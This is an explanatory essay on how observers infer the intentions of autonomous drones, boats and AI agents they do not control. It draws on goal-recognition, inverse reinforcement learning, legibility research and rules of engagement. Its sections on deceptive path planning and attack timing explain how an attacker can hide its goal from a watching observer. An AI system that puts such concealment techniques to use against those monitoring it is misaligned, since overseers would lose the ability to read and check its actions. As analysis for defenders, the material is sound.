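# How observers read the intentions of autonomous systems they did not build

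## What an observer has to find out

Armed forces, coast guards and companies now regularly encounter autonomous systems that belong to someone else. These are machines or programs that choose some of their own actions after launch, without a person approving each one. They include many drones, some satellites, and AI agents, which are programs built on an AI model that pursue a task over many steps using tools and networks. When one of these systems behaves oddly, the observer, a state or a firm, has to judge whether harm is intended. The observer normally cannot see the system's code or orders, and may not know who runs it.

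Such meetings are becoming routine at sea. In October 2026 the US Navy confirmed that an uncrewed vessel had sailed with an aircraft carrier's strike group, which The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time* (2026) describes as a first.

Suppose, then, that a warship is crossing a busy strait in peacetime. A gray boat ten meters long, with nobody aboard, has kept pace with it for an hour. The boat turns toward the ship and holds the new course. The captain hails it by radio and hears nothing. At its present speed it will arrive in four minutes. The captain has at least six explanations to choose from:

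- **An ordered attack.** The operator, meaning whoever deployed the boat and gave it its task, sent it to ram the ship or blow up against it. American forces did something close to this in July 2026, when they used three Corsair uncrewed boats to strike a submarine and ship maintenance facility in Iran, as Barrett (2026), in *Sea drones strike Iranian port in combat first for US*, reported.
- **An ordered probe.** The operator wants to learn how close the boat can get and which radars the ship switches on.
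- **A harmless task.** The boat is mapping the seabed in parallel lines and has come to the end of one.
- **A malfunction.** The rudder has jammed, or the navigation software has lost track of where the boat is.
- **A hijacking.** A third party has broken into the boat's software or its control link and is steering it.
- **A choice by the software that nobody ordered.** Nothing is broken and no outsider is involved. The program applied its instructions to a situation its designers had not foreseen, and the result was this turn.

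The right response depends on which explanation is true. Gunfire makes sense against an attack, but against a probe it may give the operator the information the boat was sent to collect, and after a hijacking it destroys the property of a state that is itself a victim. The explanations can also combine. In *AI and International Security*, a study for the UN's disarmament research institute, Puscas distinguishes failures caused by the limits of the technology, deliberate attacks on an AI system, and errors by people who misunderstand or over-trust it, and warns that these feed one another. For example, in a US Navy test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled, and while officials were trying to fix the software, another boat ran into it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water. Reuters traced this accident and an earlier one to both software failure and human error.

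### Three meanings of "its intention"

The captain wants to know what the boat intends. That could mean what its operators want from it, what its makers built or trained it to do, or what goal it is pursuing now, and these can differ.

Suppose the whole story comes out a week later. A company built the boat for coast guards. It patrols, and when it meets a vessel it cannot identify, it closes in to photograph the hull. A university leased one to map the strait and did not know that the patrol routine was still switched on. The warship was broadcasting no identification, so the boat stopped mapping and went to read the hull number. The operator wanted a map of the seabed, the maker had designed a patrol boat, and the system's goal was to get within camera range of the warship. Of these three facts, only the system's goal would have let the captain predict where the boat was going to be in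 four minutes.

If the operator were a navy instead of the university, and the navy knew about the routine and had packed the hull with explosives, the boat would be a weapon. The maker's design and the software's goal of getting close and taking a photograph would be unchanged. An observer who obtained the full code would still miss the attack, because the code would reveal neither the navy's intent nor the explosives.

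Public disputes over real incidents confuse these meanings. On September 10, 2026, Iran's Revolutionary Guards announced that they had hit an American Saildrone, a type of uncrewed surface vessel, at the entrance to the Strait of Hormuz and stopped it from carrying out an "aggressive mission". Naval Today's *US Navy's USV hit in Strait of Hormuz, Iran reports* (2026) included the company's description of its Voyager model as a vessel for coastal surveillance and seafloor mapping that can carry radar, cameras and other equipment. This description of the maker's design neither supports nor refutes Iran's claim about the operator's purpose. An American official denied that anything had happened, telling Barrett (2026), in *US refutes claims that Iran captured Saildrone USV*, that every Saildrone was "accounted for and fully operational". The meanings are even easier to confuse with AI. Just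 Security's *The Path to War is Paved with Obscure Intentions* warns that operators, regulators and designers tend to merge into a single actor called "AI", which nobody can check beforehand or hold to account afterwards.

A system has a goal, in the sense used here, when assuming one is the best way to predict what it will do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this approach the intentional stance. If the warship changes course and the boat changes course to match, or if the boat goes around a fishing vessel in its way and resumes its approach, then "it is trying to reach the ship" predicts more than any list of rudder angles would. A boat with a jammed rudder fails this test because it carries on to wherever the ship used to be. Whether anything in the boat is conscious makes no difference to the prediction. Observers risk applying the idea too freely, because evolution, according to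 Just Security, has left people inclined to see intention where none exists. For the first minute or so, a boat with a jammed rudder looks much like one that is pursuing the ship.

### Capability, intent and the security dilemma

An observer can usually establish what a system can do much more easily than what somebody intends to do with it. When the Revolutionary Guards captured an American underwater drone in the Strait of Hormuz on September 8, 2026, Iranian television showed its sensors and body panels in close-up. Outsiders could soon identify it as a Dive-LD, made by the American firm Anduril, but they could not tell from the footage what it had been doing there. American forces had used uncrewed vessels in that war for surveillance, for rescuing downed pilots and for attack, according to The Maritime Executive's *IRGC Captures U.S. Drone Sub in Strait of Hormuz*.

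Sometimes the capability is plainly lethal and the intent stays open anyway. In December 2023 the destroyer USS Mason shot down an attack drone that was heading toward it. Officials described this as self-defense and added that they were not sure the ship was the target, as Correll (2023), in *USS Mason takes down drone for at least the second time this*, reported. The crew acted on the drone's type and course, which is what they had. (Whether a given course amounts to "hostile intent" under a navy's rules of engagement is a legal question with its own tests.)

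An observer often cannot infer a state's intentions from whether its weapons look defensive. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the political scientist Jervis (1978) attributes this to the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make other states less safe, whether or not it wishes them harm. Britain before the First World War needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open. The same navy could seize German colonies and cut off German trade, so Germany had grounds for alarm even if Britain wanted only safe shipping. In such cases, each side arms against the other's precautions and takes the other's response as proof of hostility. Jervis adds that states tend to underestimate how threatening they look, which makes the mistake harder for them to notice.

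The dilemma would nearly vanish if defensive weapons looked different from offensive ones. Diplomats spent years between the world wars trying to distinguish the two. The Spanish delegate Salvador de Madariaga thought this was hopeless, since a weapon is offensive or defensive "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis is more optimistic, because forts and fixed guns can keep an enemy out but can't invade anyone. For that reason, a committee of military experts at one of the conferences proposed immobility as the mark of a purely defensive weapon. Uncrewed vessels do poorly on that test. The Voyager, for example, can stay out for up to 100 days between service stops and carries whatever payload the mission requires. Boats that a state posts along a strait for early warning of an attack could also be used to guide one.

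Scholars of international relations disagree about how far a state can escape this. According to *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, offensive realists hold that states cannot know one another's motives, while defensive realists hold that a state can reveal peaceful motives by changing its military posture. Autonomous weapons seem to support the offensive realists' view, at least for now. In *A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence*, Sacks (2023) points out that the United States and China keep the workings of their autonomous weapons secret, so neither can tell whether the other's are for attack or defense. Sacks adds that both countries see an advantage in moving first. Jervis regarded the combination of these two conditions as the most dangerous.

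How sure an observer needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Jervis contrasts Britain after the Napoleonic Wars, an island that could safely wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear, with Austria, which bordered strong neighbors and could not. Similarly, a captain whose hull would survive the worst damage a ten-meter boat could do can let the boat come closer and learn more.

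### Accidental, inadvertent and deliberate escalation

A misjudged encounter can grow into a larger conflict in several ways. Accidental escalation starts from an event that nobody intended. For example, the boat's steering fails, the boat hits the warship, and the warship's government retaliates. Inadvertent escalation starts from an intentional act that turns out to be more provocative than expected, as when the operator sends the boat in for a closer look, unaware that the captain treats anything inside 500 meters as an attack. In deliberate escalation, the operator knows the captain's limit and crosses it on purpose.

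An observer has to find out whether a system crossed a line deliberately, without knowing the line was there, or by accident. A threat works only against a deliberate crossing. Someone who does not know about the line has to be told, and a mechanical fault has to be repaired. History has many examples of both unknowing and accidental crossings. German bombers hit London by mistake on August 24, 1940. The British raided Berlin the following night, and that raid contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities for months. In 1950, UN forces advanced into North Korea after their commanders had considered and dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention, and China entered the war.

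A turn that the software chose and nobody ordered counts as an accident, though not a clear-cut one, because the operator meant to launch the boat but did not intend the turn. From the warship's bridge, it looks the same as the other two.

In a wargame by RAND, a research organization that does much of its work for the US military, the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. An article from the Washington think tank CNAS (2024) argues that truly inadvertent wars are rare, and that few wars have begun without a decision by political leaders. They can both be right, because an accident at sea may cause a crisis in which leaders then choose to fight, based partly on what they think the machine was doing.

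### What changes when nobody is aboard

A captain who meets a crewed vessel can call its bridge, and a boarding party can question its sailors afterwards. The Iranians who pulled the Dive-LD from the water had the whole vehicle but no crew to question.

Even if the captain reaches the operator, the operator may not know the answer. A few weeks before the collision off California, another autonomous boat suddenly accelerated while under tow, capsizing the support boat and throwing its captain into the water. This surprised even the people responsible for the boat, who were there when it happened. The problem is worse when a neural network makes the decisions because, as Sacks writes, engineers struggle to trace why it chose one action over another, and so to predict the next. It used to be fairly implausible for a navy to say it didn't know why its own ship did something, but with an autonomous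 boat this can be true.

Claiming a malfunction is also convenient. Ali and Brock (2026), in *Iran says it captured US submarine drone in Strait of Hormuz*, reported that the US said the captured underwater drone had malfunctioned more than a day earlier. That may well be true, and Iran had no obvious way to check. But even a real malfunction would explain only how Iran got the drone, not what it was doing there. The US was at war with Iran, and the American military said the drone had been surveying the area "in support of ongoing operations". The excuse may also work less well than those who use it expect. Just Security cites research suggesting that national security experts are less forgiving of lethal errors by AI-directed systems than of human ones, because they want to punish the rival for handing the decision to a machine.

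With some systems, observers also have less time to judge intent. CNAS (2021) describes a fear common to Chinese and American scholars that combat will speed up until people can no longer follow it, let alone manage escalation. A wind-powered Saildrone doesn't pose this problem, but a fast boat at close range leaves an observer minutes, and a program inside a computer network may leave much less.

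Invisible changes are the biggest problem for Jervis's scheme. He took some comfort in the fact that a state planning an attack must first build and deploy weapons, which is slow and hard to hide, so its neighbors get a warning. Overnight, a software update can turn a survey boat in port into one that hunts ships, without adding any part to the hull. Last month's observations of the boat then count for less than they would for a ship whose crew and guns had stayed the same.

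An empty boat is also a more tempting target. Iranian forces seized American Saildrones at least twice in 2022 and returned them under pressure, with no reported shots fired. Sacks expects removing people from the line of fire to lower the political barriers to using force. But a clash over an unmanned boat may still spread beyond the machines. In September 2026, American forces struck two Iranian boats that were trying to seize an American surface drone, according to a report on a Greek defense news site (Σταύρου, 2026, *Η CENTCOM χτύπησε δύο ιρανικά σκάφη που προσπαθούσαν να «αρπάξουν» ένα αμερικανικό*).

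Much of this problem is older than autonomous systems. Someone still launches an autonomous boat for a reason, and the observer still has to infer that reason from the boat's course and speed, its location, relations between the two countries and what the other side did last time. Crewed boats can also be hard to read, because crews lie on the radio, disobey orders and make mistakes. In August 1964, two American destroyers with full crews and working radios fired for hours in the Gulf of Tonkin at North Vietnamese attackers who were not there, and the United States bombed North Vietnam in response.

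## Inferring a goal from observed behavior

People usually work back from a boat's course to the reason for it in their heads. Computer scientists have turned the same inference into a calculation called goal recognition, which finds the goal that best explains a sequence of observed actions. The observer first lists the goals the system might have and gives each one a prior probability, meaning how likely it seemed before the system did anything unusual. The observer then asks how likely each goal would make the behavior that actually occurred, and combines the two numbers with Bayes' rule:

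$$P(G \mid O) = \frac{P(O \mid G)\,P(G)}{\sum_{G'} P(O \mid G')\,P(G')}$$

Here G is one of the goals and O is the observed behavior. P(O | G) is the likelihood, the probability of seeing that behavior from a system with that goal. P(G | O) is the posterior, the probability that the system has that goal given the observed behavior. The sum in the denominator covers every goal on the list, so the posterior probabilities add up to 1.

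Suppose a drone is approaching a naval base where officers estimate that 2 percent of approaching drones are hostile. It turns onto a course that 60 percent of hostile drones take at some point but only 3 percent of harmless ones do, so a hostile drone is 20 times as likely to take it. Out of 1,000 approaching drones, 20 would be hostile and 980 harmless. Twelve of the hostile drones and about 29 of the harmless ones would take the course, so the probability that this drone is hostile is 12 out of about 41, or 29 percent.

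It is easy to hear "20 times likelier" and conclude that the drone is almost certainly hostile. The harmless drones outnumber the others 49 to 1, though, and a factor of 20 doesn't make up for that. (Whether 29 percent justifies shooting depends on what each mistake would cost.)

The answer depends heavily on the prior. If the officers had started at 0.2 percent, the same turn would have raised their estimate to 4 percent, and if they had started at 10 percent, to 69 percent. Two governments can therefore agree on every detail of a drone's flight and still disagree about its intent, because one of them was already expecting an attack.

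If the drone also stops broadcasting its identity, and that too is 20 times more likely from a hostile drone, the probability that it is hostile rises from 29 to 89 percent. But multiplying the two factors is valid only if the clues are independent once the goal is known. A power failure might both silence the transmitter and disrupt the steering, and an observer who treats these as separate signs of hostility would be counting the same fault twice.

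### Running a planner backwards

The 60 percent and the 3 percent were invented, and a real observer needs a way to estimate such numbers. One way is to assume that the system pursues its goal fairly efficiently, and to work out what efficient pursuit of each possible goal would look like. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) builds a model on this assumption, which it takes from Dennett's intentional stance. The modeled agent usually picks the most efficient action toward its goal, and the less efficient an action is, the less often the agent picks it. A parameter called β sets how strongly the agent favors efficient actions, from almost always taking the best route when β is high to wandering when it is low.

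They then tested whether people reason this way. Sixteen volunteers watched short animations of a dot moving across a grid 17 squares wide and nine high. The experimenters told them that each dot was an alien heading for one of three marked goals. A wall stood in the way, sometimes with a gap in it. The animation paused partway, and the volunteers rated how likely each goal was.

When a dot moved around a wall that had a gap in it, the volunteers rated the goal straight through the gap as less likely, because an agent heading there would have taken the shortcut. Across 99 animations, their ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the predictions of a version of the model in which agents occasionally change goals. A version with one fixed goal reached only 0.82, because it could account for a change of direction only as an error in movement.

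A much cruder rule, that the goal is whatever the dot last moved toward, correlated at 0.96 with people's judgments. It failed mainly in the few cases where the latest steps were ambiguous and the earlier ones were not. These correlations measure how well the model predicts people's judgments, not how often those judgments are right, since the dots had no goals.

In 2010, Ramírez and Geffner, in *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners*, found a way to get likelihoods out of ordinary planning software. For each candidate goal, the software solves two problems. It finds the cheapest plan that includes the observed actions, and the cheapest plan that does not. Writing Δ for the first cost minus the second, the likelihood is

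$$P(O \mid G) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\beta \Delta}}$$

A large positive Δ means that the observed behavior would be an inefficient way to pursue the goal, so it is evidence that the system does not have that goal.

Computing the plan that avoids the observations helps distinguish goals that fit the observed behavior equally well. Suppose an agent can move only up, down, left and right, and its three possible goals are straight above it, above and to the left, and above and to the right. It takes a step up. This step is on a shortest route to all three goals, so the length of the best plan that includes it does not distinguish them. But an agent bound for the left or right goal could have begun with a sideways step without lengthening its route, while any other first step would have lengthened the route to the goal straight above. The step therefore makes that goal more likely. *Goal Recognition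 over Imperfect Domain Models* (2020) compares this to the "but-for" test of causation, which here means checking whether the behavior would have happened without the goal.

Ramírez and Geffner's main illustration is an agent that takes an indirect route across an 11-by-11 grid with six possible goals. Straight steps cost 1 and diagonal steps cost √2. After six steps, Δ is about 3.2 for goal A and 0.8 for goal C, so with β set to 1 the likelihoods are 4 percent and 30 percent. Goals A, B and C lead the ranking at first, then C and D. E, the agent's actual goal, takes a clear lead only after the eleventh step. An observer who had to act halfway through would have acted on the wrong goal despite calculating correctly.

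In a simulated computer intrusion with 15 possible goals, the method always ranked the true goal first when given a tenth of the attacker's actions, though an average of 1.8 goals tied for first. Given half of the actions, it ranked only the true goal first. The conditions were favorable because the simulated attacker followed an optimal plan, every recorded action was correct, and the true goal was always on the list.

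In practice, an observer's list of possible goals can be incomplete. The posterior probabilities always add up to 1, so if the true goal is missing, its share goes to the others. For example, a captain may not know that some patrol software approaches unidentified ships to photograph them. The captain will then divide the probability among an attack, a probe and a jammed rudder, and may become confident in one of these wrong explanations.

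### When two goals share a path

Observed behavior can change the relative probability of two goals only if it is more likely under one than under the other. If a harmless goal and a hostile one call for exactly the same movements, the likelihood ratio is 1, so a goal with a prior probability of 2 percent still has a probability of 2 percent after an hour of observation.

In the maze experiment, two of the goals lay behind the wall, in the upper and lower right-hand corners. When the wall had no gap, the shortest path to either goal went around its end. Baker and colleagues found that viewers rated the two goals about equally likely until the dot had passed the end of the wall and its next step showed which one it was heading for.

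The gray boat in the strait is harder to read, because a boat coming to photograph the warship's hull and one coming to blow up against it can hold the same course until they are within camera range. The captain can become practically certain that the boat is heading for the ship without learning anything about whether it carries explosives. Satellites with different goals can follow the same path for far longer, since one sent to inspect another satellite and one sent to disable it both have to get close first.

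A better radar would not help the captain, because it would only measure the shared path more precisely. The observer needs evidence from something other than the path, such as how low the hull sits in the water, or paths that separate sooner. In the maze, a gap in the wall made the paths separate sooner. Going around the wall despite the gap was evidence against one of the goals well before the dot reached the corner, whereas going around a solid wall showed little because there was no other way.

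An observer can sometimes act so that different explanations of a system's behavior predict different responses. For example, a warship can change course to see whether a boat follows. This test distinguishes a pursuer from a survey boat or a boat with a jammed rudder, but it can't distinguish a photographer from an attacker, because both will follow.

### From destinations to preferences

A state that has watched a rival's drones for a year may need to know not only where they are going but also what they are designed to optimize, so it can predict what they will do in new situations. Inverse reinforcement learning tries to infer this from their behavior, in the form of a reward function, which is a rule that scores each action in each situation. Ordinary reinforcement learning works in the other direction, finding the behavior that scores highest under a given reward function.

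Inferring a goal from behavior is difficult because many reward functions fit the same observations. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). An extreme case is a reward of zero for everything, under which no action is better than any other, so whatever the system does is optimal. They proposed preferring rewards under which the observed behavior beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but the observations do not show that it picks the true reward.

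Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out that an agent's reward stays ambiguous even with perfect information about its optimal behavior, so more data of the same kind doesn't settle it. For a class of problems in which agents partly randomize their choices, they show that watching an agent pursue the same reward in sufficiently different environments helps identify that reward. An observer may therefore learn less about a drone's goal from a thousand flights along one border in calm weather than from a handful of flights in varied conditions.

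All of this assumes that the agent is good at getting what it wants. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They treat behavior as the product of a hidden reward and a hidden planner, which turns the reward into actions with whatever skill or bias it has. Any behavior is compatible with any reward, given a suitable planner. A boat that heads straight for a warship might value hitting it and steer well, or value staying away from it and steer exactly wrongly. Both explanations predict the same movements at every moment.

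Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simple explanations doesn't rule out the second, backwards one. If simplicity is measured by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, the backwards explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, since it only flips two signs. Some explanations are simpler still, such as "it values nothing and just does this". Observing the agent in more tasks need not help either, because the argument already assumes the observer knows exactly how the agent behaves. The observer has to make an assumption about how competent the agent is, and that assumption has to come from outside the observations.

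This shouldn't worry a captain much for the next four minutes, because if two explanations predict the same movements, the captain can prepare for those movements without choosing between them. The choice matters afterwards, when a government has to decide whether to protest, or whether to expect the same behavior once the manufacturer has fixed a bug. It also matters more for machines than for people. Nobody seriously suspects a human helmsman of trying to avoid a ship and doing the exact opposite every time, but a flipped sign is an ordinary programming error. People share a rough sense of how competent another person is likely to be, but they have no comparable sense for a rival's software.

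### Rare attacks and unfamiliar machines

Counting how past attackers behaved, without relying on a theory, gives an imprecise estimate because attacks are rare. Suppose a base has logged 150 drone approaches, of which three were attacks, and two of the three attackers took the suspicious course. The standard 95 percent confidence interval for the share of attackers that take this course then runs from about 9 to 99 percent. Even if the base knows that exactly 3 percent of harmless drones take it, the probability that the next drone on this course is hostile lies between 6 and 40 percent. The three attacks would also be a poor guide to the next one if the attacker has changed its methods since.

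The harmless cases are more plentiful, but they may come from the wrong kind of craft. Human pilots rarely fly straight at a warship by accident, because they know it looks threatening and could get them killed. A mapping drone flying parallel lines will do it whenever one of those lines points at the ship. If 30 percent of harmless drones take the suspicious course, rather than the 3 percent seen among piloted aircraft, the likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 2, and the posterior probability from 29 percent to 4. An air-defense system tuned on piloted aircraft would raise false alarms over harmless drones. It could also miss an attack along a route that no pilot would choose.

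The value of β has the same weakness, since it describes how closely a particular kind of agent sticks to efficient routes. Baker and colleagues ran a second experiment with the same sorts of path, in which volunteers judged the dot's goal at an earlier moment. This time the instructions said scientists were unsure how the aliens decided where to go. The best-fitting β dropped from 2 to 0.5. The harder task may account for some of the drop, but the volunteers may also have given each movement less weight because they were less confident about how the aliens worked. That would be a reasonable response to an unfamiliar machine, and it means the observer has to watch longer before reaching any conclusion.

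### Moving for an audience

The analysis so far assumes that the system acts as if nobody were watching. An operator who knows that an observer is inferring the system's goal, formally or by instinct, can choose a path that makes the goal clearer or hides it.

Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, distinguish predictable motion from legible motion. Motion is predictable if it matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. It is legible if an observer who does not know the goal can identify that goal quickly and confidently. Their experiments confirmed that the two properties can conflict. When a robot's hand reaches for one of two objects that are close together, a direct reach is predictable, but for much of the way it could be aimed at either object. A reach that curves away from the other object is less predictable but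 makes the goal much clearer.

The same geometry applies to boats. Suppose a delivery boat is bound for a pier, a warship is anchored two kilometers to the left of the pier, and the boat starts about ten kilometers from both. *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) models an observer who considers a path exponentially less probable as its cost increases. Here, cost is distance in kilometers, and the observer initially considers the two destinations equally likely.

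If the boat heads straight for the pier, at the halfway point it has gone only 0.2 kilometers out of its way for a trip to the warship, so the observer gives the pier a 55 percent probability. If the boat instead swings out to the right and is 1.5 kilometers off the direct line at halfway, the observer gives the pier 68 percent. The detour adds about 0.4 kilometers to the whole trip.

Swinging out further keeps raising the calculated probability of the intended goal, but *Generating Legible Motion* (Dragan and Srinivasa, 2013) found that exaggeration made motion easier to read only up to a limit, beyond which viewers became confused and less confident about the robot's intent. This is probably because the calculation includes only a fixed list of goals, while a person who sees a boat veering wildly begins to consider other explanations, such as a broken rudder. A warship's crew might reach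 that limit sooner than the novices in these studies, who had no reason to fear the robot.

Legible motion also depends on the operator acting in good faith. An attacker whose target is on the left can also swing out to the right and then turn left at the halfway point, adding only a little over a kilometer to its trip. An observer learns more from actions that a hostile operator could not copy without seriously hurting its own plans.

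*Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) addresses the opposite problem, how to hide a goal from an observer. In its example, a convoy is taking an important person to one of five destinations, and an observer is waiting to send an assassin to the right one. To hide its destination for as long as possible, the convoy can "show the false" by driving as if to another destination, or "hide the real" by keeping to a route on which the true destination never stands out.

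Now suppose the boat is an attacker whose target is the warship. It can show a false goal by heading for the pier and turning late. Or it can hide its real goal by driving up the middle, staying equally far from the pier and the warship, so that the observer's estimate stays at 50 percent. It then turns left when it is level with the two. This second route is 11 kilometers long, only one kilometer longer than the direct route.

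It can't last forever, though. On every path that ends at the target there is a last deceptive point, after which the true goal is the likeliest one until the end. Masters and Sardina found that this point cannot come closer to the target than a certain radius. The edge of the zone is where the two goals are equally probable. In their version of the cost-difference method, that happens where the boat has made equal progress toward each, comparing its remaining distance with the distance from the start. The closest such point lies between target and decoy, and a little algebra gives its distance from the target:

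$$r = \frac{d(\text{target}, \text{decoy}) + d(\text{start}, \text{target}) - d(\text{start}, \text{decoy})}{2}$$

In the example, r is one kilometer, which a boat doing 40 knots covers in about 50 seconds. If the pier were six kilometers from the warship instead of two, and the two were still equally far from the boat's starting point, r would be three kilometers and the captain would have nearly two and a half minutes. A ship can therefore gain warning time by anchoring away from places that innocent boats want to reach. The worst position is directly between the boat and the pier, where r is zero because the direct route to the pier passes through the warship's position, so an attacker does not need to disguise its course.

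The radius is a guarantee only for an observer who starts with the goals equally probable. An observer who starts at 2 percent for an attack needs much more evidence to reach even odds. For that observer, the result also depends on β, which reflects a guess about how efficiently such boats travel. On the same path, the calculated probability of an attack when the boat touched the hull would be 13 percent with β at 1 per kilometer and 98 percent with β at 4.

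Military software was slow to take deception into account. *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning* (Kott and Ownby, 2015), written during a Pentagon program on anticipating enemy actions that began in 2004, describes an earlier battle-planning tool called CADET. It used rules to predict enemy reactions, for example that enemy artillery within range will fire on a unit passing through another unit's lines. Nine officers graded plans without knowing which came from software, and gave CADET's an average of 4.2 out of 10, against 4.4 for those by army staff. The officers never felt that CADET paid too little attention to the enemy, but it did not reason about concealment or deception. Benke, Papasimeon and Miller (2021) wrote that studies of simulated military operations still typically left out explicit models of deception.

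### Programs that label intent

Several groups have built software that infers intent. Their results depend heavily on what they used as ground truth, the correct answers they scored the software against.

In an early example, *Hostile Intent Identification by Movement Pattern Analysis*, Biswas and Nene (2015) trained a small neural network to pick out hostile vessels among five moving objects on a simulated radar screen, using 494 records of the objects' positions. The network made no mistakes on the tenth of the data held back for testing. But the correct answers came from the simulation, in which a hostile vessel was one that went on to attack.

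The test was probably also too easy. To stop the network from memorizing which object number was the hostile one, the researchers copied each record with the objects numbered in every possible order, making 120 versions of each scene. If they split the data into training and test sets after this step, as their description suggests, nearly every test scene had renumbered copies in the training set. The network recognized attacks similar to those it had trained on, and they planned to retrain it when it missed a new one.

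Intrusions into computer networks offer more data because every machine keeps logs, but the logs still record only actions. Moskal and Yang (2020), in *Cyberattack Action-Intent-Framework for Mapping Intrusion Observables*, observe that alerts from intrusion-detection systems do not necessarily reveal what the attacker wants. They propose sorting alerts into 11 broad categories, such as reconnaissance, privilege escalation (gaining more control over a machine than one should have) and destruction of data. They avoided categories that a defender could not establish from the alerts alone. The resulting categories describe an action's immediate effect more than its purpose, since a spy, a blackmailer or a competitor could steal the same files for different reasons.

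In *Modeling Behavioral Preferences of Cyber Adversaries Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Shinde and Doshi (2025) tried to infer attackers' preferences from logs of six intrusions. Red teams, experts who play the attacker, staged the intrusions for a program of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Shinde and Doshi's software connects related events into a graph and searches it for patterns that match known attack techniques. In the largest case, it reduced a graph with 469,094 links between programs, files and network connections to 17 attacker actions. Inverse reinforcement learning then assigns weights to six preferences, including causing serious damage, staying in the system for a long time and erasing evidence.

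Nobody had recorded what the red teams preferred, so Shinde and Doshi checked the results in two ways. First, they compared the rankings from two learning methods. The correlation between the rankings was 0.94 in four of the six cases, 0.82 in another and 0.77 in the last, where the agreement was not statistically significant. With only six items to rank, a correlation of 0.94 means that two neighboring items swapped places. Second, they compared the inferred preferences with the known storyline of each attack. In five cases the top group matched the storyline's list exactly, and in the sixth it included one extra preference.

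These are good results for a hard problem, but matching the storyline is a weak test. The model defines a preference for erasing evidence by the act of erasing it, and the storyline lists the same acts, so the match mainly confirms that the software read the logs correctly. Every case was also a known attack. The experiment didn't test the model on administrators, customers or stray programs, so it gives no false-alarm rate, which a firm would need before treating an unfamiliar agent as an intruder.

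The results also have the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described. In one intrusion, the attacker neither gained higher privileges nor erased the malicious file, and the software gave negative weights to damage and to erasing evidence. It counted a failure to do something as a preference against doing it. Some of the target computers crashed during the staged attacks, and this method would not distinguish an intruder who lost the connection in a crash before erasing the evidence from one who did not mind being found.

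## When suspicion justifies a response

The officers at the naval base have to decide what to do about a drone that they consider 29 percent likely to be hostile. They can make two mistakes. Let F be the cost of firing at a harmless drone, and W the cost of waiting while a hostile one attacks, each measured against the cost of having decided correctly. If p is the probability that the drone is hostile, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and waiting has an expected cost of pW. Firing is the better choice when pW is larger than (1 − p)F, which rearranges to

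$$p > \frac{F}{F + W}$$

If a successful attack would be four times as bad as destroying a harmless drone, F is 1, W is 4 and the threshold is 20 percent. The drones' owners would presumably weigh these harms differently. With these values, the officers should fire at a drone that has a 29 percent chance of attacking, although it is probably harmless. Firing at 100 such drones would destroy 71 harmless ones, for a total harm of 71, while waiting every time would let through 29 attacks, for a total harm of 116.

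Nobody can measure F and W precisely, since they combine lives, equipment and the risk of war, but every decision implies a ratio between them. Officers who hold fire at 29 percent are acting as if a wrong shot were at least two-fifths as bad as a missed attack. The probability can be just as uncertain. For the base with only three logged attacks, it could have been anywhere from 6 to 40 percent, a range that includes the 20 percent threshold.

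### Empty targets and short warnings

The threshold depends on how bad each mistake would be. If the aircraft might be carrying passengers, F could be 50 instead of 1, and the officers would need to be 93 percent sure it was an attacker before shooting it down. If it is a cheap drone with no one aboard, F might be 0.25, and 6 percent would be enough. At that threshold, they could be shooting down 16 harmless drones for every attacker.

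That assumes the owners don't retaliate. If there is a 5 percent chance that they do, and retaliation would mean a loss of 20, then F goes up by 1 and the threshold rises to 24 percent. So an uncrewed target keeps F low only if any dispute that follows would also do little harm. The threshold also rises when the observer is protecting something uncrewed. If the drone is approaching an uncrewed patrol boat instead of a base, W might be only 0.5, and with F at 1 the threshold is 67 percent.

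Warning time matters because waiting is less risky when the observer can still fire later. Suppose a captain expects another minute of watching to reveal what an approaching boat is. A shot now would certainly stop the boat, and a shot in a minute would stop it nine times in ten. Waiting then risks only a tenth of W, or 0.4, so the captain should fire immediately only if the probability of an attack is above 71 percent. At the last moment when a shot could work, the threshold drops to 20 percent. A captain who has waited and still puts the probability at 29 percent should then fire, even though the boat has done nothing new.

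Watching a boat for another minute doesn't help if harmless and hostile boats would follow the same path during that time, and a fast attacker leaves no time to wait.

### Hostile acts and hostile intent

Navies give their captains rules of engagement, which are orders about when forces may fight, rather than a percentage of certainty to reach before responding. Much of the American standing rules is secret, but *Rules of Engagement* (2020), a chapter in a handbook for American military lawyers, sets out the main definitions, which date from 2005.

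American forces may defend themselves against a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. A hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or other people and property they have been told to protect. Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against any of these. Both definitions also cover force used or threatened to stop American forces from carrying out their mission. Whether force is imminent depends on "all facts and circumstances known to U.S. forces at the time", and imminent "does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous".

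Under these rules, "hostile intent" describes a threat as it appears from the facts known to the unit, whatever anyone actually intends. A captain could therefore find hostile intent in a boat that a university had leased to map the seabed, and could fire at it without breaking the rules.

Several features of the rules favor firing. A commander has both a right and an obligation to defend the unit. Forces should try to calm the situation if time and circumstances permit, but they don't have to. They may respond with more force than they face, as long as the nature, duration and scope of the response don't exceed what is needed to be decisive. Once a senior authority has declared a force hostile, units may attack it without waiting for threatening conduct, so an observer only has to determine whether an autonomous boat belongs to that force.

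Allies may judge the same boat differently. Most European countries base self-defense on domestic law and define it much more narrowly. Gaston (2017) writes that this can limit soldiers' ability to respond to ambiguous threats.

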